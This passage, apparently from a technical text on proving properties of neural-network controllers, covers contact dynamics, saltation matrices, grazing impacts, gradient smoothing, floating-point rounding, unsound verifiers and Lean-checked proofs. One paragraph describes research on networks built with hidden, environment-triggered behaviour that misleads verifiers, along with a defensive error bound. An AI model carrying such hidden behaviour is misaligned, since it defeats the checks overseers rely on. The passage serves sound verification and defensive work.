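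Smoothness can make exact verification harder in theory. Bournez and colleagues point out that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several smooth activations, including arctan and the Gaussian. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, a problem that is probably outside NP. The NP-completeness mentioned earlier for smooth activations depends on allowing a small error. These worst-case results do not support the idea that smooth networks are easier to verify in general.

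The controller's training method may matter more than its activation function. Li and colleagues report that, in a two-dimensional quadrotor task, a model trained directly on the verifier's bounds took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

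## Contact, impact and events in simulators

The pendulum simulator is smooth apart from its clips, so a controller with tanh units would leave few kinks in the closed loop. But in a simulator for a walking or grasping robot, the equations of motion change whenever something touches the ground, so the closed loop is non-smooth even with a smooth controller.

Contact forces are zero while two bodies are apart and switch on when they meet. In the standard Coulomb model, dry friction opposes sliding with a force of fixed size, so the force jumps when the sliding changes direction. While the bodies stick, friction takes whatever value up to that size keeps them from sliding. A rigid impact changes the velocity instantly. Many simulators also end an episode when the robot falls, which makes the total reward jump.

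### A mass that bounces once

A mass starts at height q₀ and moves down at speed 1, without gravity. It bounces off the floor and keeps its speed. Its height at time T is |q₀ − T|, which has a kink at q₀ = T. Its velocity at time T jumps from 1 to −1 as q₀ increases past T. For masses that have already bounced (q₀ < T), the slope of the height with respect to q₀ is −1, because a mass that starts higher hits the floor later and has less time to rise.

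Now simulate this with steps of h = 0.1, and reverse the velocity whenever the next step would end below the floor. After ten steps (T = 1) the heights are:

| Starting height | Simulated height | Exact height |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

As the starting height increases, the simulated height rises with slope +1 but drops by 2h whenever the starting height passes a multiple of h, so its average slope is −1. A smaller step makes the drops smaller and more frequent, but the slope between them stays +1. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) reports this wrong sign at every step size tried with an elastic impact.

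A slope of +1 is correct for a proof about the simulator, because the simulated map has that slope between the jumps. It is wrong only for the physical mass and for any training method that uses the slope to improve a controller.

### Return maps

A return map, or Poincaré map, maps a system's state at one crossing of a chosen surface to its state at the next, for example from one footfall to the next. A fixed point of this map corresponds to a motion that repeats, such as a steady gait.

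Suppose a ball keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce and an actuator in the floor adds 1 m/s. The impact speed then changes from one bounce to the next by

v⁺ = 0.8v + 1.

The fixed point is 5 m/s, and every run converges to it by the contraction theorem with q = 0.8. Each cycle contains exactly one impact, so the return map is smooth even though the motion isn't.

The time of an event usually depends on the state and has no simple formula. *Continuation of Periodic Orbits in Conservative Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses the implicit function theorem to differentiate this time, which works if the trajectory crosses the event surface at non-zero speed. If the order of events also stays the same, the return map is continuously differentiable (C1) near the cycle, and the Newton-type theorem for smooth maps can apply.

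Such a proof assumes that the motion switches exactly at the event. A fixed-step simulator does not switch exactly then, so a proof about its orbits still needs the stacked system, with each box entirely on one side of the contact threshold.

### Correcting the derivative at an impact

Two runs that start slightly apart reach the floor at slightly different times. In between, one follows the motion after the impact while the other still follows the motion before it. The saltation matrix includes this difference in timing. Let γ(x) = 0 be the event surface, R the reset, and f⁻ and f⁺ the velocities of the state just before and after the event. If neither the surface nor the reset depends on time, the formula that Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023) derive in *Saltation Matrices* becomes

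Ξ = DR + (f⁺ − DR·f⁻)·Dγ / (Dγ·f⁻),

where D stands for the Jacobian. To derive it, displace the state by δ. The displaced run reaches the surface later by −Dγ·δ/(Dγ·f⁻). During that time the two runs separate at the rate DR·f⁻ − f⁺. Multiplying these and adding DR·δ gives Ξ·δ.

For a ball under gravity a that hits the floor at speed u and rebounds at speed e·u, Ξ has rows (−e, 0) and ((1 + e)·a/u, −e) in height and velocity coordinates. For the mass without gravity and with e = 1, Ξ is minus the identity, which gives the correct slope of −1. The Jacobian of the reset alone has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so it gives the same wrong sign as the simulator.

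Kong and colleagues illustrate the error with a cloud of balls that drop onto a slope and then slide along it. The reset changes only the velocities, so its Jacobian predicts that the balls keep their spread perpendicular to the slope, even though they all end up on the slope. The saltation matrix removes that spread.

The eigenvalue test for stability also works for a cycle with impacts, if the matrix product includes both the saltation matrices and the Jacobians of the smooth stretches, in the order they occur. If the system's equations don't depend on time, one eigenvalue is always 1, because a shift along the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. The test then applies only to the other eigenvalues.

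The formula covers one event at a time. If two feet land at once, Kong and colleagues recommend the Bouligand derivative, which uses a different matrix for each order in which the feet could land. The formula also divides by Dγ·f⁻, so an interval proof has to show that this speed is non-zero throughout the box.

### Grazing impacts

The entry (1 + e)·a/u grows without limit as the impact speed u approaches zero. An impact at zero speed, where the body only just touches, is a grazing impact.

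Throw a ball upwards at speed v₀ towards a ceiling at height H. It reaches the ceiling only if v₀² ≥ 2aH, and hits it at speed √(v₀² − 2aH). Gravity changes the velocity at a constant rate throughout, and the impact changes it once. At a later time T, while the ball is still falling, its velocity is therefore

v(T) = v₀ − aT − (1 + e)·√(v₀² − 2aH),

without the last term if the ball never reaches the ceiling. With e = 0.8, a ball that would have risen 1 mm past the ceiling changes its velocity by 0.25 m/s on impact. For a ball that would have risen 0.01 mm past it, the change is still 0.025 m/s. The overshoot is a hundred times smaller, but the effect is only ten times smaller.

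This map is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant near the grazing speed. The contraction theorem and the Krawczyk test with Lipschitz matrices therefore fail on any box that contains that speed. Brouwer's theorem and topological degree still apply because they need only continuity. The Krawczyk test with slope matrices also applies if its center is away from the grazing state, since the slopes of a square root from any other center are bounded.

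Return maps of mechanical systems have the same square root. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* (2015) describes Nordmark's standard model of an oscillator that can hit a stop. The map is linear for runs that miss the stop and contains a square root for runs that hit it. The singularity appears in the trace of the Jacobian but not in its determinant. Similarly, the determinant of Ξ in the ball example is e² at every impact speed.

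The unbounded slope also affects stability. According to *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit* (2026), cycles that appear when an oscillator begins to graze the stop are unstable, except at special ratios of its natural frequency to the driving frequency. In *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited*, Simpson and Ghosh (2026) study cases where the square root vanishes after several applications of the return map. They modify the map to avoid the singularity, so they can use the implicit function theorem again.

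### Softened contact laws

Many physics engines replace the rigid impact with a force that grows gradually. The simplest version is a spring with stiffness k that pushes once the body is below the floor. The force then has only a kink where contact begins, but a body of mass m that arrives at speed u sinks u·√(m/k) into the floor and stays in contact for a time π·√(m/k).

A 1 kg body that hits a contact spring of stiffness k = 10⁶ N/m at 1 m/s penetrates 1 mm and stays in contact for 3.1 milliseconds. Semi-implicit Euler is stable only for steps below 2·√(m/k), here 2 milliseconds, which is already the default step of MJX, a version of the MuJoCo simulator that supports automatic differentiation. MuJoCo's contact law is more elaborate, but it also lets bodies overlap and increases the force as they do. Paulus and colleagues found that the gradients of MuJoCo's contact law become accurate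 with small enough steps, unlike those of the elastic impact.

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, use a law that multiplies the contact force by

1/(1 + e^(−κd)),

where d is the depth of overlap and is negative when there is a gap. The factor is smooth everywhere, but it is never zero, so forces act before the bodies touch. Paulus and colleagues show that forces at a distance can make a simulated four-legged robot hover as if on a soft mat.

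The factor has no kink, so it would pass a smoothness check. But its second derivative reaches about 0.096·κ², or 8,700 for κ = 300, so a Newton-type proof may need a very small box. The proof would also describe a robot on which the ground force acts before contact, and transferring it has the same limits as described earlier for softplus.

### Averaging over random perturbations

Randomized smoothing leaves the simulator unchanged and averages its results over random changes to the input. If w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the averaged function is

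F(θ) = E[f(θ + w)],

where E denotes the average over w. Its derivative is

F′(θ) = E[f(θ + w)·w]/σ².

The formula contains no derivative of f, so an estimate of F′ from it is called zeroth-order. F is the integral of f(y) times the density of a normal distribution centered at θ, so θ appears only in the density, which is smooth. When f is bounded, for example, F is therefore smooth even where f jumps. If f is Lipschitz, F′ also equals E[f′(θ + w)], and averaging simulator derivatives gives a first-order estimate.

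Let f be the step function, 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. F(θ) is then the probability that w ≥ −θ, and

F′(θ) = e^(−θ²/(2σ²))/(σ·√(2π)).

At θ = 0 with σ = 1, this is about 0.40. The zeroth-order formula gives the same number, because f(w)·w equals w when w is positive and 0 when w is negative, and its average is 1/√(2π). But every first-order sample is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero with no variance.

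Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order formula correct but doesn't help in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, about one sample in 2,500 lands on it and gives a slope of 1,000, while the others give zero. With 100 samples, the estimate is exactly zero 96% of the time. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) calls this "empirical bias" and gives friction as an example. Simulators often replace the jump in Coulomb friction with such a ramp, and a narrower ramp is more realistic.

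A proof needs guaranteed bounds, which sampling can't provide. If f lies between 0 and 1, standard bounds require about 7.3 million samples to estimate F at a single θ to within 0.001 with a one-in-a-million risk of error. That risk never reaches zero, and a box contains infinitely many values of θ. Even an exact average describes a different map from the original. In the relay-like rule from earlier, averaging sign(x) over symmetric noise creates the same false fixed point at zero as tanh did.

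### Experiments with simulator gradients

Suh and colleagues compared first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates in 2022. In one task, a block had to push another to a target within 200 steps. First-order gradients did better with soft contact springs (k = 10), and zeroth-order gradients did better with stiff ones (k = 1,000). In another task, a controller with 21 parameters had to hit balls with a paddle, and the controller trained with first-order gradients still missed many of them. Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the two estimates and relying on the zeroth-order one where they differ too much.

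Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed the bias in tasks with explicit jumps, but attributed the trouble with stiff springs to variance. The mixing rule needed thresholds from 0.005 to 10⁸, depending on the task. On simulated walking and hopping robots with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual, weighting the two estimates by their variance alone worked well, and the mixing rule did no better. Variance therefore seems to be the larger problem on these benchmarks. The tasks with jumps matter more for a prover, because they show that consistent gradient samples are not evidence of smoothness.

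Smoothed contact models have also helped with planning. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) used one to estimate which states a robot could easily reach from its current state. This let a random tree search plan through many contacts without listing every combination of them.

More recently, Paulus and colleagues tried to keep contacts hard. They let the simulator shorten its steps during contact, and tested it on 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm cube. With the standard simulator's gradients, estimates of the side length that started at 6 or 14 cm stalled or made little progress towards the true value. Adding artificial forces that act at a distance fixed this, and adaptive steps made the estimate more accurate. They use these forces only to compute gradients, not to simulate motion, so the robot doesn't hover.

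The method also controlled a simulated hand with 39 muscles. Gradient-based planning reliably swapped two balls in the hand, while a planner that tried up to 1,024 random action sequences struggled.

Gradients with artificial forces are not derivatives of the simulated map, so they cannot supply the bounds Z0 and Z2. They can still help find a candidate or the matrix A, neither of which has to be exact. Adaptive steps have the drawback of adding small jumps to the map, because the simulator accepts or rejects each step by comparing an error estimate with a threshold.

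Aditya and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to imitate running, jumping, fighting and dancing. When a contact force exceeded 400 newtons, they simulated ten slightly perturbed copies for two control steps and averaged the results. They then tested the controllers five times on each motion in MuJoCo.

| κ | Force factor at a gap of 1 cm (d in meters) | Falls in 20 runs | Extra foot penetration in training |
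|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 27% | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 5% | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

This is strong evidence that a controller trained with very soft contact learns the wrong physics. At κ = 300, the controllers followed three of the four motions more closely than ones trained with PPO, a standard method that doesn't use simulator derivatives. PPO had a slightly smaller error on the jump, but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The controllers also ran on a real robot, though Aditya and colleagues offer only videos as evidence of how well they performed.

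During training, the simulation continues from the average of the ten copies. If some have bounced and others haven't, this average may be a state that none of them could reach. Aditya and colleagues also note that averaging derivatives can't generally recover the effect of a jump, so they keep κ finite.

Another approach keeps the exact contact conditions and differentiates their solution. Ménager, Montaut and colleagues (2025) do this for deformable robots in *Differentiable Simulation of Soft Robots with Frictional Contacts*.

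### Contact controllers with stability proofs

A rigid contact has the same mathematical form as a ReLU. The force and the gap are both at least zero, and their product is zero, because a force acts only when the gap is closed. *Contact-Aware Controller Design for Complementarity Systems* (2019) used such conditions to design stable controllers that respond to measured contact forces and contain no neural networks. *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), by Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues, combined the conditions for the contacts with those for a ReLU controller and searched for a Lyapunov function for the whole system.

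If the matrix that multiplies the forces in these conditions is a P-matrix (all its principal minors are positive), the forces are unique and the closed loop is Lipschitz and piecewise affine. Enumerating activation patterns then works as before, with each contact as an additional on/off unit.

Aydinoglu and colleagues proved results for three systems with contact (the networks for the cart-pole and the five carts have two layers of ten units each):

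- A cart-pole between two soft walls converges to the target from every starting state. The model is linear around the upright position and advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.
- A box with Coulomb friction converges to a region around the target, but not to the target itself.
- Five carts that push each other through soft springs also converge to a region around the target. Their model leaves out momentum.

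These contact models are much softer than a foot hitting the ground. The cart-pole's walls have a stiffness of 1, so pressing 10 cm into one produces a force of 0.1 newtons, while the pole weighs about 10 newtons. The printed matrix also gives the wall forces the opposite sign from the printed equations, which would make the walls pull the pole in. Anyone relying on this proof should check the sign in the code and run it again.

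Friction keeps the box at rest wherever the controller pushes with less than 0.981 newtons, so the box has a range of fixed points. No test that proves a fixed point is unique can succeed there.

The search took about two seconds for 20 neurons and 195 seconds for 60. With 100 neurons, it ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB but took 23 minutes on one with 16 GB. With 140 neurons, it ran out of memory again. No published proof seems to cover a neural controller that walks or grasps with hard impacts.

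## Checking that the proof covers the controller that runs

A proof can be correct for a formula that differs from the code that runs. This may be true of the cart-pole proof with soft walls, because its printed matrix gives the wall forces the wrong sign. Anyone relying on a proof has to compare the function it covers with the code that runs, including the arithmetic and the simulator, and then decide how far to trust the program that produced the proof.

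The first check is whether the proof and the deployed code use the same formula. Cyranka and colleagues run their controllers in PyTorch, but their prover is a Julia program, so each closed loop exists in two versions. A quick test is to run the deployed code at a few thousand states, including the corners of the proof's boxes. Each output should lie in the interval that the prover's function returns for the same state, widened to allow for rounding. One output outside its interval shows that the versions differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the test states may miss a branch. The weights should also be copied exactly between the programs. A single-precision number needs nine significant decimal digits to survive the conversion to text and back, and printing a formula to only three decimals changes the controller.

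### Rounding turns the map into a staircase

Deployed controllers use floating-point numbers or, on small devices, fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places. In both formats, the output stays constant over a short range of inputs and then jumps to the next number the format can store. Strictly speaking, neither the Newton-type theorem nor Brouwer's theorem applies to a map with such jumps.

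With c = 1, the running example has its fixed point at 22/17 ≈ 1.294, which no binary format can store exactly. Suppose the program computes each next state exactly and then rounds it to a multiple of 1/256. Near the fixed point, the state n/256 goes to (563.2 − 0.7n)/256 before rounding. For n = 331 the new numerator is 331.5, halfway between 331 and 332, so the next state depends on how the program rounds ties.

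| Rounding rule | Long-run behavior near 1.294 |
|---|---|
| To nearest, halves up | No fixed point; runs alternate between 331/256 and 332/256 |
| To nearest, halves down | One fixed point, 331/256 |
| Always down (truncation) | A fixed point at 331/256 and a cycle between 330/256 and 332/256 |

Under truncation, a run from x = 1 ends in the cycle and never reaches the fixed point.

The location of the long-run states does carry over. If the grid has width q, rounding to nearest adds an error of at most q/2. The map has Lipschitz constant 0.7, so a state at distance d from the true fixed point moves to a distance of at most 0.7d + q/2. Over many steps the rounding errors add up to at most

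(q/2)·(1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + …) = (q/2)/0.3 ≈ 1.67q,

which is 0.0065 for q = 1/256. Truncation can be off by a full grid step, which doubles the bound to 0.013. Any bounded run on a grid must eventually repeat, because it has finitely many states to visit. So the existence of some periodic orbit is trivial for deployed code, and the useful part of the proof is the bound on where it lies.

A safety claim can still hold despite implementation error when the Lipschitz constant is not below 1. The same map sends [1.2, 1.4] into [1.22, 1.36], so any implementation whose next state differs from the map's by at most 0.02 also stays in [1.2, 1.4].

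Proofs of unstable orbits carry over less well. Take

x⁺ = 2x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

on [0, 1]. It has a fixed point at 2/3, and a Newton-type proof finds it easily, since the kink is 1/6 away. The slope there is −2, so errors double at every step. In double precision this formula happens to involve no rounding at all, and each step removes one binary place from the state. A run from the double closest to 2/3 therefore reaches exactly 0 after 54 steps and stays there. Every other double in [0, 1] also ends at 0, so the code has no periodic orbit apart from that rest state. The real map has infinitely many.

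### Proving safety first and choosing the number format afterwards

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) proves that a controller is safe for unlimited time despite errors up to some size δ, then chooses a number format that keeps the errors within δ.

The first step is to check that the control rule leaves any room for error. Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses its speed v towards the wall at least once every T seconds. The rule "v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p" is safe in exact arithmetic, but at the wall it allows only v = 0, so any positive error causes a crash. Letting the robot reverse helps, but making it brake earlier doesn't, because small errors can still carry it forward a little in each cycle. Teuber and colleagues treat this as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks the error, and they call a rule robust if the controller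 can always win.

For a controller f, the condition to verify is then

p − T·(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0 for every p ≥ 0 and every ε between −δ and δ.

An ordinary verifier can treat ε as one more input. For a simple robot controller with T = 1, the proof allowed errors of up to 0.25 in both the speed and the measured distance. The tool Daisy then chose the number formats. A 32-bit version had an error of at most 0.0000054, far smaller than necessary. A version with at most 17 bits was still accurate enough and took 30 clock cycles instead of 68.

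Realistic networks gained much less. A cruise-control network with 256 ReLU units needed a mix of 31 and 32 bits and ran no faster than the plain 32-bit version. Two aircraft-collision networks needed 42 bits. More usefully, the work showed that the published cruise-control rule was not robust, because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and verified the network against it with δ = 1. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for the original specification, which did not allow for errors.

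If a controller picks the highest-scoring action, any error can flip the choice near a tie, so the proof must show that both actions are safe there. One such proof covers a cruise controller with three actions and δ = 0.01.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) presents a similar method for checking safety over a limited time. The method combines reachable sets with an error allowance. It proved 7 of 12 benchmarks safe with an allowance of 10⁻³ and 8 with an allowance of 10⁻⁵.

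### Verifiers that are unsound for deployed networks

A verifier can handle its own rounding errors correctly and still give a wrong answer about the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, trace this to the order and precision of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. An interval calculation in the second order returns [1, 1], which is right for exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 produced by the first order. On parallel hardware the order can change between runs, so the same state can produce different actions.

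Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks with hidden behavior that appears only in a particular deployment environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. An honestly trained controller is unlikely to contain such behavior, but a prover can still guard against it. The error in a single-precision sum of n products, added in any order, is by a standard bound at most about n·6·10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values, barring overflow and underflow. For a unit with 400 inputs, the factor is about 0.000024. Carrying these errors through the network gives a δ for the robustness proof. A hidden term as large as 2⁵³ would make δ so large that the proof would correctly fail.

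Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A program that bounds SoftSign by evaluating only the ends of an interval can therefore be wrong by about 6·10⁻⁸. Computed values of functions such as tanh and sine can also differ between mathematical libraries, so the description of the controller should name the library.

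Verifying the C code itself would avoid the problem, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

Specialized neural-network verifiers can also be wrong about the exact network. In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot compared several on nine small problems in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each reported proofs of two properties for which other tools found counterexamples. PyRAT controls its rounding only on a CPU, where it settled one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the false proofs, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They had also switched off the counterexample searches that these tools normally run first. The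 false proofs are still a good reason for the interval recheck described earlier.

### Another integrator or step size

A fixed point usually remains a fixed point when the step size changes. Explicit Euler has a fixed point where s + h·f(s) = s, which means f(s) = 0, so for every h its fixed points are the rest states of the differential equation. Their stability can change, because a disturbance that decays at rate λ in the differential equation is multiplied by 1 − hλ at each simulator step. When hλ > 2, this factor is below −1 and the disturbance grows.

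Periodic orbits are more fragile. The harmonic oscillator x″ = −x moves around a circle in the plane of position and velocity and returns to its start after time 2π. The earlier example from Cyranka and colleagues applies Euler's method to the angle, which keeps every state on its circle. A simulator would normally apply the method to position and velocity, and then the state may leave its circle.

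| Method, h = 0.05 | Effect over one turn | Periodic orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | Returns to its start | Every circle |
| Explicit Euler | Distance from the center grows by 17% | None |
| Implicit Euler | Distance from the center shrinks by 15% | None |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Stays on an ellipse | None, because the states never exactly repeat |

Explicit Euler multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²) at every step, so no positive step size gives a periodic orbit. In coordinates that turn the ellipse into a circle, each step of semi-implicit Euler is a rotation by an angle φ with cos φ = 1 − h²/2. At h = 1 this angle is 60 degrees, and every run repeats after six steps. At h = 0.05, cos φ is 0.99875. By a classical theorem, an angle that is a rational fraction of a full turn can have a rational cosine only if the cosine is 0, ±½ or ±1. The angle at h = 0.05 is therefore not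 a rational fraction of a full turn, and these runs never repeat.

The oscillator is an extreme case because a run that leaves its circle does not tend to return to it. If a smooth system has a cycle that attracts nearby runs exponentially, a simulator with small enough steps has a closed curve close to that cycle. Nearby simulated runs converge to this curve, although the states on it may never repeat.

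To cover a range of step sizes, the prover can put an interval for h into the bounds Y, Z0 and Z2. If the theorem's inequalities hold, an orbit with that number of steps exists for every h in the interval. A new integrator requires a new proof, and so does the continuous system, where the prover has to enclose the integration error of every step. A digital controller on a physical machine usually holds each action constant until the next one, so the right model is a continuous plant with a controller that acts at discrete times.

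### Bugs in the prover

A mistake in the map, the derivatives or the interval arithmetic can produce a false theorem without warning, whereas a bug that produces a bad candidate or a bad matrix A only makes the proof fail.

A good test is to give the prover problems it must fail on. It should find no fixed point for the thermostat-like rule or for x + 1/x, and its smoothness check should stop on the running example with c = 0.5. It should also fail if someone moves a good candidate by more than the box's radius. Repeating the proof with a second interval library guards against errors in the first library.

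A proof assistant removes more of the risk. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro, 2026) proves the Newton-type theorem in Lean. An outside program supplies the candidate, the matrices and the proposed bounds as rational numbers. Lean then checks that the bounds hold and that the theorem's conclusion follows, so nobody has to trust the outside program.

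Lean can do these calculations in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof, or in faster compiled code. With compiled code, Lean records the result as an extra axiom, and the reader has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime too. The general theorem and a square-root example need only Lean's standard axioms. A proof about the Lorenz equations needs seven extra ones: three for the candidate's error, one for the Jacobian and three for the candidate's size. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof uses, and anyone who receives a Lean proof should run it.

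The framework doesn't yet cover neural controllers. Its examples are polynomial equations and differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides, and none of them contains ReLU, clip or sine. One version of its theorem needs a derivative only inside the ball around the candidate, so it would work for a controller whose kinks lie outside that ball. For the running example with c = 1, Lean could certify the zero of 1.7x − 2.2, but someone would still have to prove in Lean that this formula equals the closed loop throughout the ball.

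Lean also doesn't check that the formula matches the deployed program. According to *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks in Lean, Lean's kernel cannot check claims about the floating-point operations that Lean runs, because external code performs them. *TorchLean* provides a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic that Lean can execute, and a simpler model for proofs. The simpler model rounds after each operation and leaves out infinities and NaN, so applying its theorems to the real program requires a separate argument that the program never produces those values.

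### A checklist

The last column applies the questions to a published result, the 28-step pendulum orbit for Landajuela's formula.

| Question | What to ask for | The 28-step orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Which function? | Exact weights or coefficients, and the code for one step | The printed formula, with clipped torque and speed |
| Which box? | The center and radius for every state | The table lists the starting state to five decimals, but no radius |
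| Which theorem? | Its hypotheses, and whether it gives existence, uniqueness or stability | Newton-type: exactly one orbit in the box, with nothing about stability |
| Which operations were checked for kinks and poles? | A list, with the distance to the nearest one | Both clips and the division by cos θ; the speed clip is closest, with a margin of about 0.003 |
| Which arithmetic? | The number format, rounding rule and order of operations, or an error bound that covers them | Real numbers; the orbit is unstable, so rounding errors grow about 8.8-fold per turn |
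| Which simulator? | The integrator, step size and order of updates | Explicit Euler with h = 0.05, which is not the training simulator |
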